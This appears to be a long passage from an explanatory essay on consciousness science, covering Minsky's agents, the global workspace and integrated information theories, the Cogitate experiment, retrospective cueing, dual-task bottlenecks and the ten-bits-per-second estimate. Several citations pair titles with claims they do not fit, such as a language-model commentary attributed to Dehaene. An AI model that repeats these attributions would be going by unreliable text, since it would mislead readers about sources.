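In Minsky's section *Conflict*, a child is playing with blocks. A higher agent, Play-with-Blocks, has activated both Builder, which makes towers, and Wrecker, which knocks them down. Eventually the tower is high enough for Wrecker, but Builder is still set to add to it. A designer could let Wrecker decide, but Minsky thinks that in a real child the outcome depends on many other agents.

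He suggests that the conflict moves up to higher-level agents. While it lasts, it weakens Play-with-Blocks, which has been suppressing Play-with-Dolls and Play-with-Animals. If one of these takes over, the child leaves the tower and picks up, say, a doll. If the conflict continues, it also weakens Play, the agent above all three, which has rivals such as Eat and Sleep. The child may then go looking for food without having settled how tall the tower should be.

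Minsky calls this the *principle of noncompromise*. In his definition, given in MIT's *Glossary of Terms* for the book, the longer an agent's subordinates are in conflict, the weaker the agent becomes against its own competitors. Nothing has to understand the conflict or decide which side is right, since an agency that can't settle its conflicts loses control to one that can. Some agents in this society are superior to others, but none is in charge of them all, so Play, Eat and Sleep compete with nothing above them to choose the winner.

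The principle can also improve a judgement. In *Papert's Principle*, Minsky (1988) gives the example of a child deciding which of two glasses holds more water. One agent responds when the water is taller and another when it is thinner. An administrative agent called Appearance reports "more" if only the first is active and "less" if only the second is. If both are active, it reports nothing and leaves the question to other agencies.

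Minsky also allows for supervision. A *B-brain* is a part of the brain connected only to another part, and it can detect, for instance, that the other part is repeating itself. It doesn't need to understand the problem the other part is working on, so it has much less to do than a homunculus would.

The theory shows how control could work without a central controller, but not that human minds work this way. Nobody has found Builder in a child's brain, and Minsky's design would fit many different arrangements of neurons. The theory also doesn't guarantee that the better option wins, which may count in its favour as a description of people. A child can stop building because she is hungry, without having decided anything about the tower.

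### The sandwich without a filling

In most of the models so far, the senses take in information, something in the middle thinks about it, and the muscles carry out the result, roughly in that order. Hurley called this the "classical sandwich", with thought as the filling. Nanay's *Perception, cognition, action* uses "cognition" as a placeholder for whatever happens in the middle. Several kinds of thing could fill that gap, though it is easy to assume that only one does.

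Hurley (2001), in *Perception and Action*, rejected two assumptions behind the picture, that causes run mainly from perception to action and that perception and action are merely means to each other. A person's movements constantly change what she perceives, and the brain also sends signals about a movement to its own perceptual systems. For example, when people with a partly paralysed eye muscle try to look to one side, the command to move alters their experience, and they report that the scene jumps even though the image on the retina has stayed where it was.

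Hurley proposed that the mind is divided into layers, each running from the senses to movement and back, and each suited to a certain kind of task. Reasoning might then emerge from several layers working together, without a separate place between seeing and doing. This gives less reason to propose a centre, because there is no longer an obvious place for one. But it doesn't rule one out, because a system with feedback loops can still have a bottleneck, as the global workspace does.

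### Why does experience seem unified?

All these views face the objection that experience and action seem unified. The driver saw a red ball roll into the road, not redness, roundness and rolling as three separate things. At the same time she heard her passenger and felt the wheel in her hands, and all of it seemed to belong to one experience. She also acted as one person, so her hands didn't steer towards the ball while her foot braked.

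A version of the objection goes back to Immanuel Kant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness*, he argued that a person can have a unified experience of the world only by applying certain concepts to the things in it. The encyclopedia lists Hurley among the modern philosophers who have argued this way. According to Metapsychology's review of her book *Consciousness in Action*, she traced unity partly to feedback that links perception with action. Rejecting the sandwich therefore doesn't commit anyone to a fragmented mind.

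O'Brien and Opie reply by separating an experience's content, which is what the experience is of, from its vehicle, which is the event in the brain. They argue, much as Dennett and Kinsbourne did about the ring, that the brain needn't bring neurons together to represent things as being together, any more than it needs green neurons to represent green grass. If one network represents red at a certain spot and another represents movement there, the two contents place the ball in the same location. On this account, experience is unified when its contents cohere in this way, even if separate networks carry them.

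O'Brien and Opie also count failures of coherence in their favour. Patients recovering from damage to the visual cortex may first see motion without form or colour, then a uniform brightness, then colours detached from objects, and finally colours attached to them. O'Brien and Opie argue that this is hard to explain if one mechanism both makes contents conscious and fits them together. A defender of such a mechanism could reply that the damage leaves it with too little input, so the cases favour separate tracks only modestly.

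The larger difficulty is that experiences with coherent contents need not belong to one subject. William James imagined giving each of twelve men one word of a sentence. However hard each man thinks of his word, nobody is conscious of the whole sentence. Two passengers on a bus can likewise have experiences that agree perfectly about the street without anyone having both. O'Brien and Opie suggest that a person's experiences seem to belong to one subject because they share a point of view in space, or because she keeps telling herself a story in which she is the main character. This may explain why she believes she is one subject, but it is much less clear whether it explains how her seeing and her hearing become parts of one experience. The question also arises in real cases, in patients with divided brains.

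Unified behaviour is easier to explain. The driver's right foot can't press the brake and the accelerator at once, so the processes competing for it must produce one movement or none. Her eyes, ears and hands also deal with the same street and the same ball, in one place, and when she moves, the results reach all of them. Separate systems can stay in step by responding to the same things, much as two people carrying a sofa can coordinate by feeling how it moves.

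Having one body unifies behaviour best over short periods. It prevents someone from walking in two directions at once, but it doesn't make her keep a promise next month or notice that her third reason contradicts her first. O'Brien and Opie accept that deliberate thought and attention seem to deal with one topic at a time. They, Zeki and Minsky all need to explain how many independent parts produce such an orderly sequence. Zeki's experiment already raises this problem, because a person who answers that the pattern was red when it moved up must somehow combine the results of two visual areas in one sentence. Zeki thinks this binding happens after perception, outside the visual brain, but he doesn't say what does it.

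### The driver with nobody in charge

If Zeki is right about the lag, the driver saw the ball's red colour slightly before she saw it roll. The order didn't affect her foot, which responded to the movement.

On O'Brien and Opie's theory, the driver had many experiences as she braked, including the pressure of the seat and the sound of the engine. She was also conscious of the child at that moment if a network in her visual system had settled into a pattern representing a small figure at the kerb, even though she noticed the child only later and might have denied seeing anyone. Dehaene would call the same content preconscious, so he and O'Brien and Opie could agree on everything her brain did and still disagree about what she experienced.

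Minsky would look for the agents that controlled the driver's leg. Something like Keep-Driving controlled it until the approaching ball strengthened a rival agent, and no further agent had to approve the change. Hurley would think it a mistake to look for a decision between the driver seeing the ball and moving her foot, because her eyes were already turning towards the ball and the slowing of the car was changing what she saw.

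## Is there a moment at which something becomes conscious?

Several of the theories discussed so far need a moment at which a content becomes conscious. For Merker, this happens when a signal crosses a threshold in the midbrain, for O'Brien and Opie when a network settles, and for the workspace theorists when a content ignites. Dennett and Kinsbourne say there is no such moment. Experimenters can now time brain activity well enough to test some of these claims, and they have mostly tested the workspace theory.

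### What each side expects

Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, state the strongest form of the workspace claim, that to be conscious of a piece of information is for it to enter the workspace, "nothing more, nothing less". They put ignition at about 250 milliseconds after the stimulus and treat it as all-or-none. A barely detectable stimulus should therefore produce a large response on some trials and a small one on others, with few responses in between.

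The multiple-drafts model implies that the same mental content starts to affect speech, memory and action at different times, and that later events, such as a question or another stimulus, help determine whether the person was conscious of it. The model doesn't predict any particular brain recording.

Workspace theorists also expect later events to matter, because a later event may bring a preconscious content into the workspace. The two sides disagree about whether, at each instant before that event, there is a fact about whether the person is already conscious of the content.

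### Two outcomes for the same sound

Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues (2021), in *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing*, looked for the two kinds of response using sounds. Twenty people listened to continuous noise in which a French vowel sometimes sounded for 200 milliseconds, at one of five levels of loudness around the point at which people can just hear it. There were 160 trials at each level and 160 with noise alone. Electrodes at 64 points on the scalp recorded brain activity. In one session the listeners identified the vowel and rated how audible it was on a sliding scale. In another, on a different day, they heard the same sounds but did unrelated tasks, such as mental arithmetic, between sounds.

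An average can't show whether a response is all-or-none. Suppose a faint vowel produces half as much activity, on average, as a loud one. Every trial may have produced half the activity, or half the trials may have produced as much as a loud vowel does and the rest none. The trials differ greatly only in the second case, so an all-or-none response should make the variation between trials peak where the vowel is just audible.

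For roughly the first 250 milliseconds, the brain's response increased gradually with the vowel's loudness. From then until about 700 milliseconds, activity varied most from trial to trial when the vowel was near the threshold of hearing, and a model with two outcomes fitted the recordings better than a graded one. When people said they had heard nothing, activity stayed near the level for noise alone however loud the vowel was, whereas a graded model predicts that it would rise with loudness. The researchers could also use the late activity to predict which vowels people would report hearing. Given one heard and one unheard trial, their method would rank the two correctly more than three times in four, even though they had fitted the model without using the reports.

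Deciding what to report is itself a choice between options, so it could have produced the two outcomes. But the same split also appeared in the session without a task, from about 300 milliseconds, though the vowels had to be slightly louder. The experimenters occasionally asked people what was on their mind. People answered "the sound" 19 per cent of the time, and brain activity between 250 and 700 milliseconds after the vowel predicted when they would.

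Workspace theorists had treated a large brain wave called the P300 as a signature of conscious access, but Sergent and colleagues found that it disappeared when people had no task. They concluded that the P300 reflects decisions. They suggested that, without a task, contents circulate in a "global playground", a smaller network that shares them without using them for anything in particular. On this view, when there is a task, decision processes join in and the playground becomes a workspace.

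The study is good evidence for the split but weaker evidence for the broadcast. Scalp recordings locate activity poorly, and the researchers couldn't rule out that the late activity in the session without a task may have stayed within the temporal lobe, which contains the areas for hearing. In that case, the brain's response would have split between two outcomes without making the vowel widely available.

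A process can also have two distinct outcomes without reaching either at a precise instant. A pencil balanced on its point falls either left or right, but the fall takes time, and there is no particular instant at which it goes from standing to having fallen. The two-outcome pattern lasted for about 450 milliseconds, and the recordings don't identify an instant in that period when the listener began to hear the vowel, so they are compatible with Dennett's view.

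### Seeing a patch after it has gone

If consciousness comes a few hundred milliseconds after a stimulus, something in between might decide whether the person sees it. Sergent, Wyart and colleagues tested this in *Cueing Attention after the Stimulus Is Gone Can Retrospectively Trigger Conscious Perception* (2013), using a single patch of stripes so faint that people often missed it. After the patch had gone, a cue drew attention to where it had been. The cue made people better at detecting the patch and judging the angle of its stripes, and they rated it as more visible.

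The cue might have made people see a patch they would otherwise have missed, or it might have preserved their memory of a patch they had already seen. Thibault, van den Berg and colleagues (2016) tried to separate these explanations in *Retrospective Attention Gates Discrete Conscious Access to Past Sensory Stimuli*. Their 17 participants watched two circles, one on each side of the screen. A striped patch appeared in one of them for 50 milliseconds. The cue was a brief dimming of one circle, either 100 milliseconds before the patch appeared or 100 or 400 milliseconds after. The participants then turned a second patch until its stripes matched the angle they remembered, and guessed if they had seen nothing.

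The researchers treated the answers as a mixture of guesses, which are equally likely to fall at any angle, and real memories, which cluster around the true one. The probability of an error of size *x* is then

*p*(*x*) = *g* / 2π + (1 − *g*) × e^(*κ* cos *x*) / (2π *I*₀(*κ*)),

where *g* is the proportion of guesses and *κ* is how tightly the remembered angles cluster. *I*₀(*κ*) is a scaling factor that makes the probabilities in the second part add up to one. If the cue protects a fading memory, it should increase *κ*. If it makes people see patches they would have missed, it should reduce *g*.

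Without a cue, people guessed on about 45 per cent of trials. Dimming the correct circle reduced this proportion, *g*, even 400 milliseconds after the patch had appeared, although the effect was only about a third as large as at 100 milliseconds. The cue made no significant difference to how tightly the other answers clustered. Thibault and colleagues concluded that attention had made people conscious of a patch after it had gone, as the workspace theory predicts.

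The researchers also ruled out an effect on memory, but their test excludes only the kind of forgetting in which the remembered angle gradually becomes less precise. A person might instead see the patch for an instant and then forget it completely. A cue that prevented some of these patches from being forgotten would reduce the number of guesses without changing the precision of the other answers. This is an Orwellian explanation, and the experiment can't distinguish it from the Stalinesque one that the researchers prefer.

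Other experimenters doubt that seeing and remembering are clearly separate. In *New Evidence for Retrospectively Cued Perception*, Szaszkó, Stolte and colleagues (2024) found that people rely more on a late cue when the target is harder to see, and took this as evidence that perception and memory are continuous. This fits the view of Dennett and Kinsbourne, who deny that a sharp line separates the two at this scale.

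Response times alone can't tell us when people became conscious of the patch. If a late cue triggers consciousness, people should become conscious later and respond later. *Retrospective auditory cues can improve detection of near-threshold visual targets* predicted this for sounds used as cues, but found that people responded faster when the sound came from the target's side. This doesn't show that consciousness began earlier, because the cue may have sped up some other part of the process.

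A more recent experiment suggests that a later cue can improve perception of some features of a stimulus but not others. In *Consciously detecting and recognizing a past visual word*, Rimsky Robert, Lisi and colleagues flashed a word among masks. According to preLights' summary of the preprint, of the same title (2026), the word lasted between 12 and 48 milliseconds, and people heard another word about 200 milliseconds after it had gone. If the spoken word was related in meaning, they were better at detecting and identifying the written one, but no better at saying whether it had been in capitals. A related word heard before the written one improved case judgements too.

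The researchers controlled for guessing, since people may well guess "doctor" after hearing "nurse", and included trials with no written word. Their explanation is that the meaning of the word was still available when the cue arrived, but the details of its appearance were not. This fits the multiple-drafts model well, since drafts fade at different rates and a probe can draw only on what is left. A workspace theorist can say that the meaning ignited without the letters. In that case, a participant may have become conscious of different features of the word at different times, and may never have become conscious of the capitals.

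### Percepts that wait for the end of a window

The psychophysicist Michael Herzog and his colleagues have studied a longer delay. In *sequential metacontrast*, a vertical line flashes in the middle of a screen, and pairs of lines then flash further and further out on either side. People see two streams of lines moving apart. They don't see the central line and, according to *Invisibility and interpretation*, can't tell whether it was there.

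The experimenters then shift the lower half of the central line slightly to the left or right. People see the shift in one of the moving streams, although every line in that stream is straight. If a later line in the stream is also shifted, the two shifts strengthen the effect when they are in the same direction and tend to cancel out when they are in opposite directions.

Drissi-Daoudi, Doerig and Herzog (2019), in *Feature integration within discrete time windows*, found that shifts could combine over as much as 450 milliseconds, depending on the person, and that people couldn't report the separate shifts. A time window for combining shifts opened when the first line appeared, and another followed it. More surprisingly, shifts that fell into different windows didn't combine, even when they were close together in space and time.

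Once a window of unconscious processing has begun, it seems hard to cut short. In *Temporal windows of unconscious processing cannot easily be disrupted*, Vogelsang, Drissi-Daoudi and Herzog (2024) flashed other objects, such as a ring, during the stream, and the shifts combined as before. The length of the window isn't fixed, however. As its title indicates, *Processing load, and not stimulus evidence* attributes the length to how much the brain has to process rather than how strong the stimulus evidence is.

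Herzog, Doerig and Drissi-Daoudi explain these results with a two-stage theory. First, the brain analyses the lines continuously, unconsciously and in fine detail. Then, at the end of the window, it produces one conscious percept of everything in it. The percept represents the duration and order of events without replaying them, just as a caption can mention a three-hour concert and take a second to read.

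Brain recordings give some support for this. Menétrey, Herzog and Pascucci (2026, *Sequential neural dynamics underlie unconscious integration and conscious perception of visual stimuli*) found a pattern of activity about 400 to 600 milliseconds after the stream began that was associated with the combined percept and with what people reported. An earlier pattern was associated with the individual lines. They propose that the change from the earlier pattern to the later one marks the shift from unconscious processing to conscious perception.

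This theory does restore a finish line, because the contents of a window become conscious only when the window ends, and all at once. It makes colour phi a Stalinesque revision, since the brain would process both spots before the person saw either. Yet on this theory, as on Dennett and Kinsbourne's, the order of events in the brain needn't be the order in which the person experiences them.

The boundaries between windows are the strongest part of the evidence. If contents competed continuously, two shifts close together in time should combine wherever they fell, and the multiple-drafts model gives no reason to expect otherwise. But the boundary was in how the brain combined the shifts, which doesn't establish that consciousness begins there. Dennett and Kinsbourne could reply that people were conscious of the central line for an instant and forgot it, or that no fact decides the matter, as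 they had said about a disc that a ring makes invisible.

The timings don't match very well either. The split for vowels began at 250 to 300 milliseconds, and the pattern for combined lines at about 400. A workspace theorist can reasonably say that ignition comes later when the brain takes longer to interpret a stimulus. But then researchers can't date an experience by adding a standard delay to the time of the stimulus, and have to find the marker each time.

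### The Cogitate experiment

The largest test so far compared the workspace theory with the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's *integrated information theory*. Tononi's theory identifies consciousness with a network's power to influence itself as a whole, measured by a quantity called phi. Its supporters think human consciousness depends mainly on the back of the cortex, and they expect activity there to last as long as the experience does.

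Supporters of both theories joined neutral researchers in the Cogitate Consortium. They agreed in advance on what each theory predicted and what would count as failure. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) sets out the plan. The neutral researchers collected and analysed the data. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

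The study had 256 participants. Functional MRI scans recorded brain activity in 120 of them, and 102 had magnetoencephalography, which detects the magnetic fields from brain activity. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. Everyone looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes and watched for two particular targets. Each picture stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The study tested whether the activity each theory requires was there when people were plainly conscious of something. The pictures were easy to see, so it didn't compare seen with unseen stimuli.

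| Question | Global workspace theory | Integrated information theory |
|---|---|---|
| Which areas carry the content? | Partly held. Prefrontal activity distinguished faces from objects with about 70 per cent accuracy, but carried no detectable information about which face or object it was, and little or none about which way it faced. | Held. Activity at the back of the cortex distinguished faces from objects with over 95 per cent accuracy and also carried the direction a face was turned. Adding prefrontal activity didn't help. |
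| How long does the activity last? | Failed. The prefrontal cortex responded when a picture appeared, but not in the predicted way when it vanished. | Mostly held. Some activity lasted as long as the picture, but information about the direction of a face faded after half a second. |
| Which areas work together? | Mixed. The agreed measure found no link with the prefrontal cortex at the predicted time, but an exploratory one did. | Failed. The areas at the back of the cortex showed no lasting synchrony. |

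The failure in the second row bears most directly on whether consciousness has a moment of onset. When a face vanishes, the person starts seeing a blank screen. According to the workspace theory, this new content has to enter the workspace, so there should be a second ignition. Of 655 electrodes in the prefrontal cortex, 123 responded when a picture appeared, but none showed the predicted responses both then and when it vanished. The method could detect this pattern, because it did so at ten electrodes in visual areas. A less strict analysis found one prefrontal electrode that responded at both times, but it did so 150 milliseconds after each change, earlier than the theory predicted.

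The results narrowly supported integrated information theory's prediction about duration. Only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the cortex stayed active for as long as the picture was shown. If experience depends on such activity, though, a lasting experience needs no separate event at its end, because it ends when the activity does.

*Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a 2026 review, notes that supporters of the workspace theory have published their own interpretation of the data. The review argues that poor sensitivity can't explain the missing ignition, because the same prefrontal sites responded strongly when the pictures appeared. Dehaene and colleagues have continued to list ignition among the well-established signatures of conscious access.

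The workspace theorists' best defence is that people weren't attending to the disappearance. The task depended on which picture appeared, not on when it vanished, so in the theory's terms the disappearance could have remained preconscious. A separate experiment with a surprise memory test confirmed that people had been conscious of the pictures, but remembering a face doesn't show that someone noticed it disappear. However, the blank screen was right where people were looking, and the workspace theorists had agreed to the prediction knowing the task.

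Defenders of the workspace theory could also say that the second ignition happened outside the prefrontal cortex. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that theorists can change the brain areas in a theory while keeping its central idea. The workspace theory would survive, but each change would make ignition less useful for working out when an experience happens, because researchers would no longer know where to look for it.

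The missing ignition weakens the main candidate for the finish line that Dennett says doesn't exist, though it doesn't confirm his own model, which makes no prediction about what electrodes in the prefrontal cortex will record. If people can go from seeing a face to seeing a blank screen without an ignition, then researchers who find no ignition can't conclude that nothing new became conscious.

### What a marker of consciousness could settle

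If researchers found a marker in the brain that matched people's reports perfectly, one could still object that it showed only when a content became reportable. Block can make this objection because he thinks phenomenal consciousness is more than access. Dennett would have to defend it differently, since on his view there is no experience beyond a content's effects. He would have to say that being reportable is one of several effects, and that the others begin at other times.

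The session without a task in Sergent and colleagues' study still depends partly on reports. The researchers link the late activity to hearing because it matched people's ratings in the other session and their answers about what was on their mind. But the session does show that the act of reporting doesn't produce the split, which rules out one of the easier objections to it.

In the cutaneous rabbit illusion, a tap near the elbow can change where a person feels a tap that landed on her wrist 400 milliseconds earlier. If the marker does show when something becomes conscious, and the delay of 250 to 300 milliseconds for vowels also applied to touch, she would become conscious of the wrist tap 100 to 150 milliseconds before anything touched her arm near the elbow. She would first feel it at her wrist and then misremember it as further up, which is an Orwellian revision. In colour phi, she would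 become conscious of the red spot only 50 to 100 milliseconds after the green one came on, a gap too small to support a conclusion without measuring both.

A theorist who uses a neural marker to date the moment of consciousness would therefore have to tell people that they had felt a tap at the wrist, although they sincerely denied it. Alternatively, he could say that ignition was delayed until the later taps arrived, but he would need recordings that showed the delay. Dennett and Kinsbourne would ask what, apart from the marker, made his verdict correct. He would have to answer by pointing to several effects that began together.

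That suggests an experiment that could change Dennett's mind. Researchers would present the same faint stimulus many times and measure separately when people became able to name it, remember it, hold back a habitual response to it and use it in a new strategy. If each ability began within a few tens of milliseconds of the split in brain activity, consciousness would have an onset by Dennett's own standard. The case would be stronger if a magnetic pulse that prevented the split also removed all the abilities at once. The "no fact" argument would then fail for any two events further apart than that interval, including the spots in colour phi, though it might still hold for events closer together.

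The workspace theorists should change their minds if the abilities began at clearly different times, in an order that depended on the task. They should also change their minds if people who were asked to report when a picture vanished did so reliably but showed no ignition anywhere in the proposed network. The second experiment would need only a small change to the Cogitate task. Recordings from single neurons, which the Cogitate study lacked, could also help. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan for testing the two theories in mice and non-human primates. Animals can't describe what they see, so the researchers will have to infer it from behaviour.

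Neither result would force Block to change his mind. If every ability began at the same moment, he could still say that the experience had started earlier, in the sensory areas, and that the marker showed when the person gained access to it.

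## Do thoughts and decisions pass through one channel?

Even if nothing marks the moment when a thought or perception becomes conscious, every decision might still have to pass through a single channel. The best evidence for this is that people are bad at responding to two things in quick succession, even when both responses are easy and use different parts of the body.

### Two easy tasks in a row

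In a typical experiment, a person hears a tone and says whether it was high or low. Shortly after the tone, a letter appears, and she presses one of two keys depending on which letter it is. If the letter comes a second after the tone, she responds to it at her normal speed. The shorter the gap, the longer she takes to respond to the letter, while her answer to the tone often hardly slows. The psychologist C. W. Telford reported delays like this in 1931. He called them the *psychological refractory period*, because a neuron that has just fired also needs a moment before it can fire normally again.

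In *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks*, Pashler (1994) reviewed the evidence and argued for a central bottleneck. Experimenters had found the delay with sights, sounds and touches, and with many pairings of hand, foot, voice and eye responses, so the tasks weren't just competing for the same finger or ear.

The bottleneck model divides each task into perceiving the stimulus (A), choosing the response (B) and carrying it out (C). Perceiving and responding can overlap with anything, but the brain can make only one choice at a time. Then

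second reaction time = max(A₁ + B₁ − gap, A₂) + B₂ + C₂,

where the gap is the delay between the two stimuli. The second choice can't start until the person has perceived the second stimulus and finished the first choice, and the formula takes whichever of these comes later.

Suppose each task takes 100 milliseconds for perceiving, 200 for choosing and 100 for responding, or 400 in total when done alone. With a gap of 50 milliseconds, the first choice ends 250 milliseconds after the letter appears, so the response to the letter takes 250 + 200 + 100 = 550. With a gap of 1,000 milliseconds, the first choice is over before the letter appears, and the response takes 100 + 200 + 100 = 400. At gaps below 200 milliseconds, shortening the gap by one millisecond lengthens the second reaction time by one millisecond. On a graph of reaction time against gap, this is a slope of −1, and Pashler reports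 that the measured slope often approaches it.

Other theories could predict a similar slope, so the better tests lengthen one stage of a task and measure which responses are delayed. Pashler compares the bottleneck to a bank with one teller. If the customer in front of you chats with the teller, you are both delayed by the same amount. If he counts his money after leaving the window, only he is delayed. Filling in your own form slowly while he is at the window doesn't delay you either.

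The measurements mostly fit the model. When people had to press three keys instead of one for the first task, they took 489 milliseconds longer to finish it, but their spoken response to the second task was delayed by only 64 milliseconds. The model predicts no delay, and Pashler suggests that on a few trials people had to correct themselves, which occupied the bottleneck again. Dimming the second stimulus slows the response to it less when the gap is short, because the extra time for perceiving it falls within the wait. Making the second choice harder adds the same delay at every gap. In an experiment by Robert McCann and James Johnston, people pressed keys according to the size of a shape, and scrambling the match between sizes and keys added about 60 milliseconds whether the gap was long or short.

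The bottleneck delays retrieving a word from memory and rotating an imagined letter, as well as choosing which key to press. But while people were choosing a response to a tone, they could search for a green T among green Os and red Ts almost as accurately as when the two tasks were well separated in time. Recognising familiar things therefore seems to happen outside the bottleneck.

People don't seem to notice the delay to their second response. In 2008 Guido Corallo, Dehaene and colleagues asked participants to estimate their own reaction times in a task of this kind, and the estimates largely left the delay out. A workspace theorist can explain this by saying that participants became conscious of the second stimulus only once the first task no longer occupied the workspace. Dennett could reply that a judgement about duration doesn't show when an experience began.

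According to *Inter-Individual Differences in Executive Functions Predict Multitasking Performance*, a simple choice can delay a second response by half a second or more, which at 30 miles per hour adds about 7 metres to a car's stopping distance. In 2006 Jonathan Levy, Pashler and Erwin Boer had people in a driving simulator brake when the car in front did, and gave them a small choice to make just beforehand. The sooner the brake lights followed that choice, the longer people took to brake, even though braking is about as well practised as any response. So the driver who saw the ball might have braked later if her passenger had just asked her to choose a restaurant.

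### Does one task wait, or do both slow down?

On the rival view, people can make two choices at once but must divide a limited capacity between them. *Dual task interference on early perceptual processing* treats the bottleneck as a special case of this sharing, in which all the capacity goes to the first task until it is finished.

The two views are harder to tell apart than they seem. Suppose the durations are the same as before, and whenever both tasks require a choice at the same time, each choice gets half the capacity and runs at half speed.

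| Gap | Bottleneck: first reaction | Bottleneck: second reaction | Equal sharing: first reaction | Equal sharing: second reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 400 ms | 550 ms | 550 ms | 550 ms |
| 150 ms | 400 ms | 450 ms | 450 ms | 450 ms |
| 1,000 ms | 400 ms | 400 ms | 400 ms | 400 ms |

The second reaction takes the same time on both views, because the brain has the same amount of choosing to do in total and the second task finishes last, so the views differ only on the first reaction. Pashler says the gap often has little effect on the first reaction but sometimes slows it, and *Evidence for capacity sharing when stopping* mentions several studies in which choosing the second response affected the first task. But experimenters usually tell people to give the first task priority, so people who could share their capacity would have good reason not to, and their results would look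 like a bottleneck.

David Meyer and David Kieras went further in *A computational theory of executive cognitive processes and multiple-task performance* (1997), which allows people to apply separate sets of rules to two tasks at the same time. They attribute the delay to the limits of eyes and hands and to the way people schedule their responses to satisfy the instructions. In 2001 Eric Schumacher, Meyer and colleagues gave people several sessions of practice and told them to treat both tasks as equally important. Some of them learned to do both at once with almost no delay. Defenders of the bottleneck answer that practice may shorten the choosing stage so much that the two choices rarely overlap. That is possible, but a bottleneck that no longer causes delays is hard to detect. Pashler himself limited his conclusions to tasks that people had practised only modestly.

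The evidence still supports the view that people need some limited resource to choose when they apply a recently learned rule, and that they usually use it for one task at a time. It does not establish that all decisions pass through a single channel.

### Ten bits a second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024; published in *Neuron* in January 2025) estimates that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

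A fast typist copies 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each new character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second. To check that slow fingers weren't the reason for this low rate, Zheng and Meister looked at people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. A champion inspected his cube for 5.5 seconds before putting on the blindfold. Specifying one of a cube's possible arrangements takes about 65 bits, so he took in 11.8 bits per second. A champion who memorised the order of a pack of cards reached about 18 bits per second.

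The light receptors in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister think much of this gap of a hundred million to one comes from the difference between the eye's parallel processing and the "strictly serial" processing they infer from the refractory period. They add that even grandmasters consider chess moves one at a time. One explanation they discuss is that thinking may have inherited this limit from the earliest nervous systems, which steered animals towards food. An animal can be in only one place and take only one path at a time.

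*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the figure measures only how quickly a person removes uncertainty about the outcome of a task. Pressing a different key counts because it changes the text, but pressing the same key harder doesn't. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would make the rate vastly higher, though he found the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight". *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that he and Andrew Pruszynski later argued, in a published comment on the paper, that the unconscious control of movement engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of a person's information.

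The rate also varies by task. Zheng and Meister's table runs from about 5 bits per second for choosing between responses to 30–50 for recognising objects. That range is narrow compared with the hundred-million-fold gap between sensory input and behaviour, but such variation would be odd if everything passed through one channel of fixed capacity.

More importantly, a low total is weak evidence about the number of channels. Ten independent processes that each answered one yes-or-no question a second would also total 10 bits a second. The driver's decision to brake carried perhaps one bit, and her nervous system was meanwhile making adjustments to her ankle, trunk and eyes that the estimate doesn't include. The claim that processing is serial still rests on the refractory period.

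### Adding two to a number nobody saw

Serial processing might also require consciousness. The earlier experiments with hidden numbers showed that people can compare a number with 5 without seeing it, and *The Flexibility of Nonconsciously Deployed Cognitive Processes* calls the effect "very robust". Jérôme Sackur and Dehaene asked whether people could also perform two operations in a row, using the result of the first in the second. In *A spiking neural architecture for conscious chaining of mental operations*, Chateau-Laurent, Eliasmith and Thill give the example of adding 2 to a digit and then comparing the result with 5.

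Sackur and Dehaene reported in *The cognitive architecture for chaining of two mental operations* (2009) that people could perform each of two operations alone on a digit hidden by a mask, but could not chain them. Even with visible digits, chaining was slow, and the operations overlapped when they should have run one after the other. When the task was to add 2 and then compare the result with 5, people began comparing the original digit with 5 before they had finished adding. For example, they first compared 4 with 5, though the sum, 6, falls on the other side of 5.

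This is in some tension with the idea of the mind as a serial machine. In lecture slides published by the Collège de France, Dehaene says that adding up the durations of the steps in a complex calculation predicts well how long people take to do it. Yet his experiment with Sackur suggests that the brain has to impose this order on processes that would otherwise start at once. A later study, *The cost of serially chaining two cognitive operations*, found that feeding one result into the next task adds time beyond the ordinary refractory delay, which also suggests that keeping steps in order takes extra work.

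*How Awareness Changes the Relative Weights of Evidence During Human Decision-Making*, which Dehaene co-wrote, points out that people may fail with hidden digits simply because a masked digit provides too little evidence to complete even the first step. The same chain of processes could then exist with and without awareness, but the hidden digit would never get through it. To rule this out, an experimenter would need to compare the hidden digit with a visible one that provides equally little evidence.

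Some researchers claim that unconscious chains occur. In 2012 Asael Sklar and colleagues showed arithmetic problems such as "9 − 3 − 4" to one eye while bright, changing patterns in the other eye kept people from seeing them. People were then slightly faster to read out the answer, 2, than other numbers. This would be a chain, since the brain would need the result of 9 − 3 before it could subtract 4. But the effect appeared for subtraction and not for addition, which is strange because most people find addition easier.

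In *A critical reexamination of doing arithmetic nonconsciously* (2018), Pieter Moors and Guido Hesselmann reanalysed the data and found only weak evidence for the effect and no good support for a difference between subtraction and addition. They also cited a failed replication, and a criticism that selecting participants who seemed unaware includes some who had seen the sums. They called the evidence inconclusive. *Unconscious Integration of Categorical Relationship of Two Subliminal Numbers* still defends a related claim, that people can combine the meanings of two hidden numbers. That could be true without any chaining, because someone who has learned that 3 and 4 make 7 may retrieve the answer in one step.

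### Choice signals across the mouse brain

Reaction times show that something delays the second choice, but not how many parts of the brain take part in each choice. Researchers have studied this in mice. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports the work of the International Brain Laboratory, in which 12 laboratories ran the same experiment.

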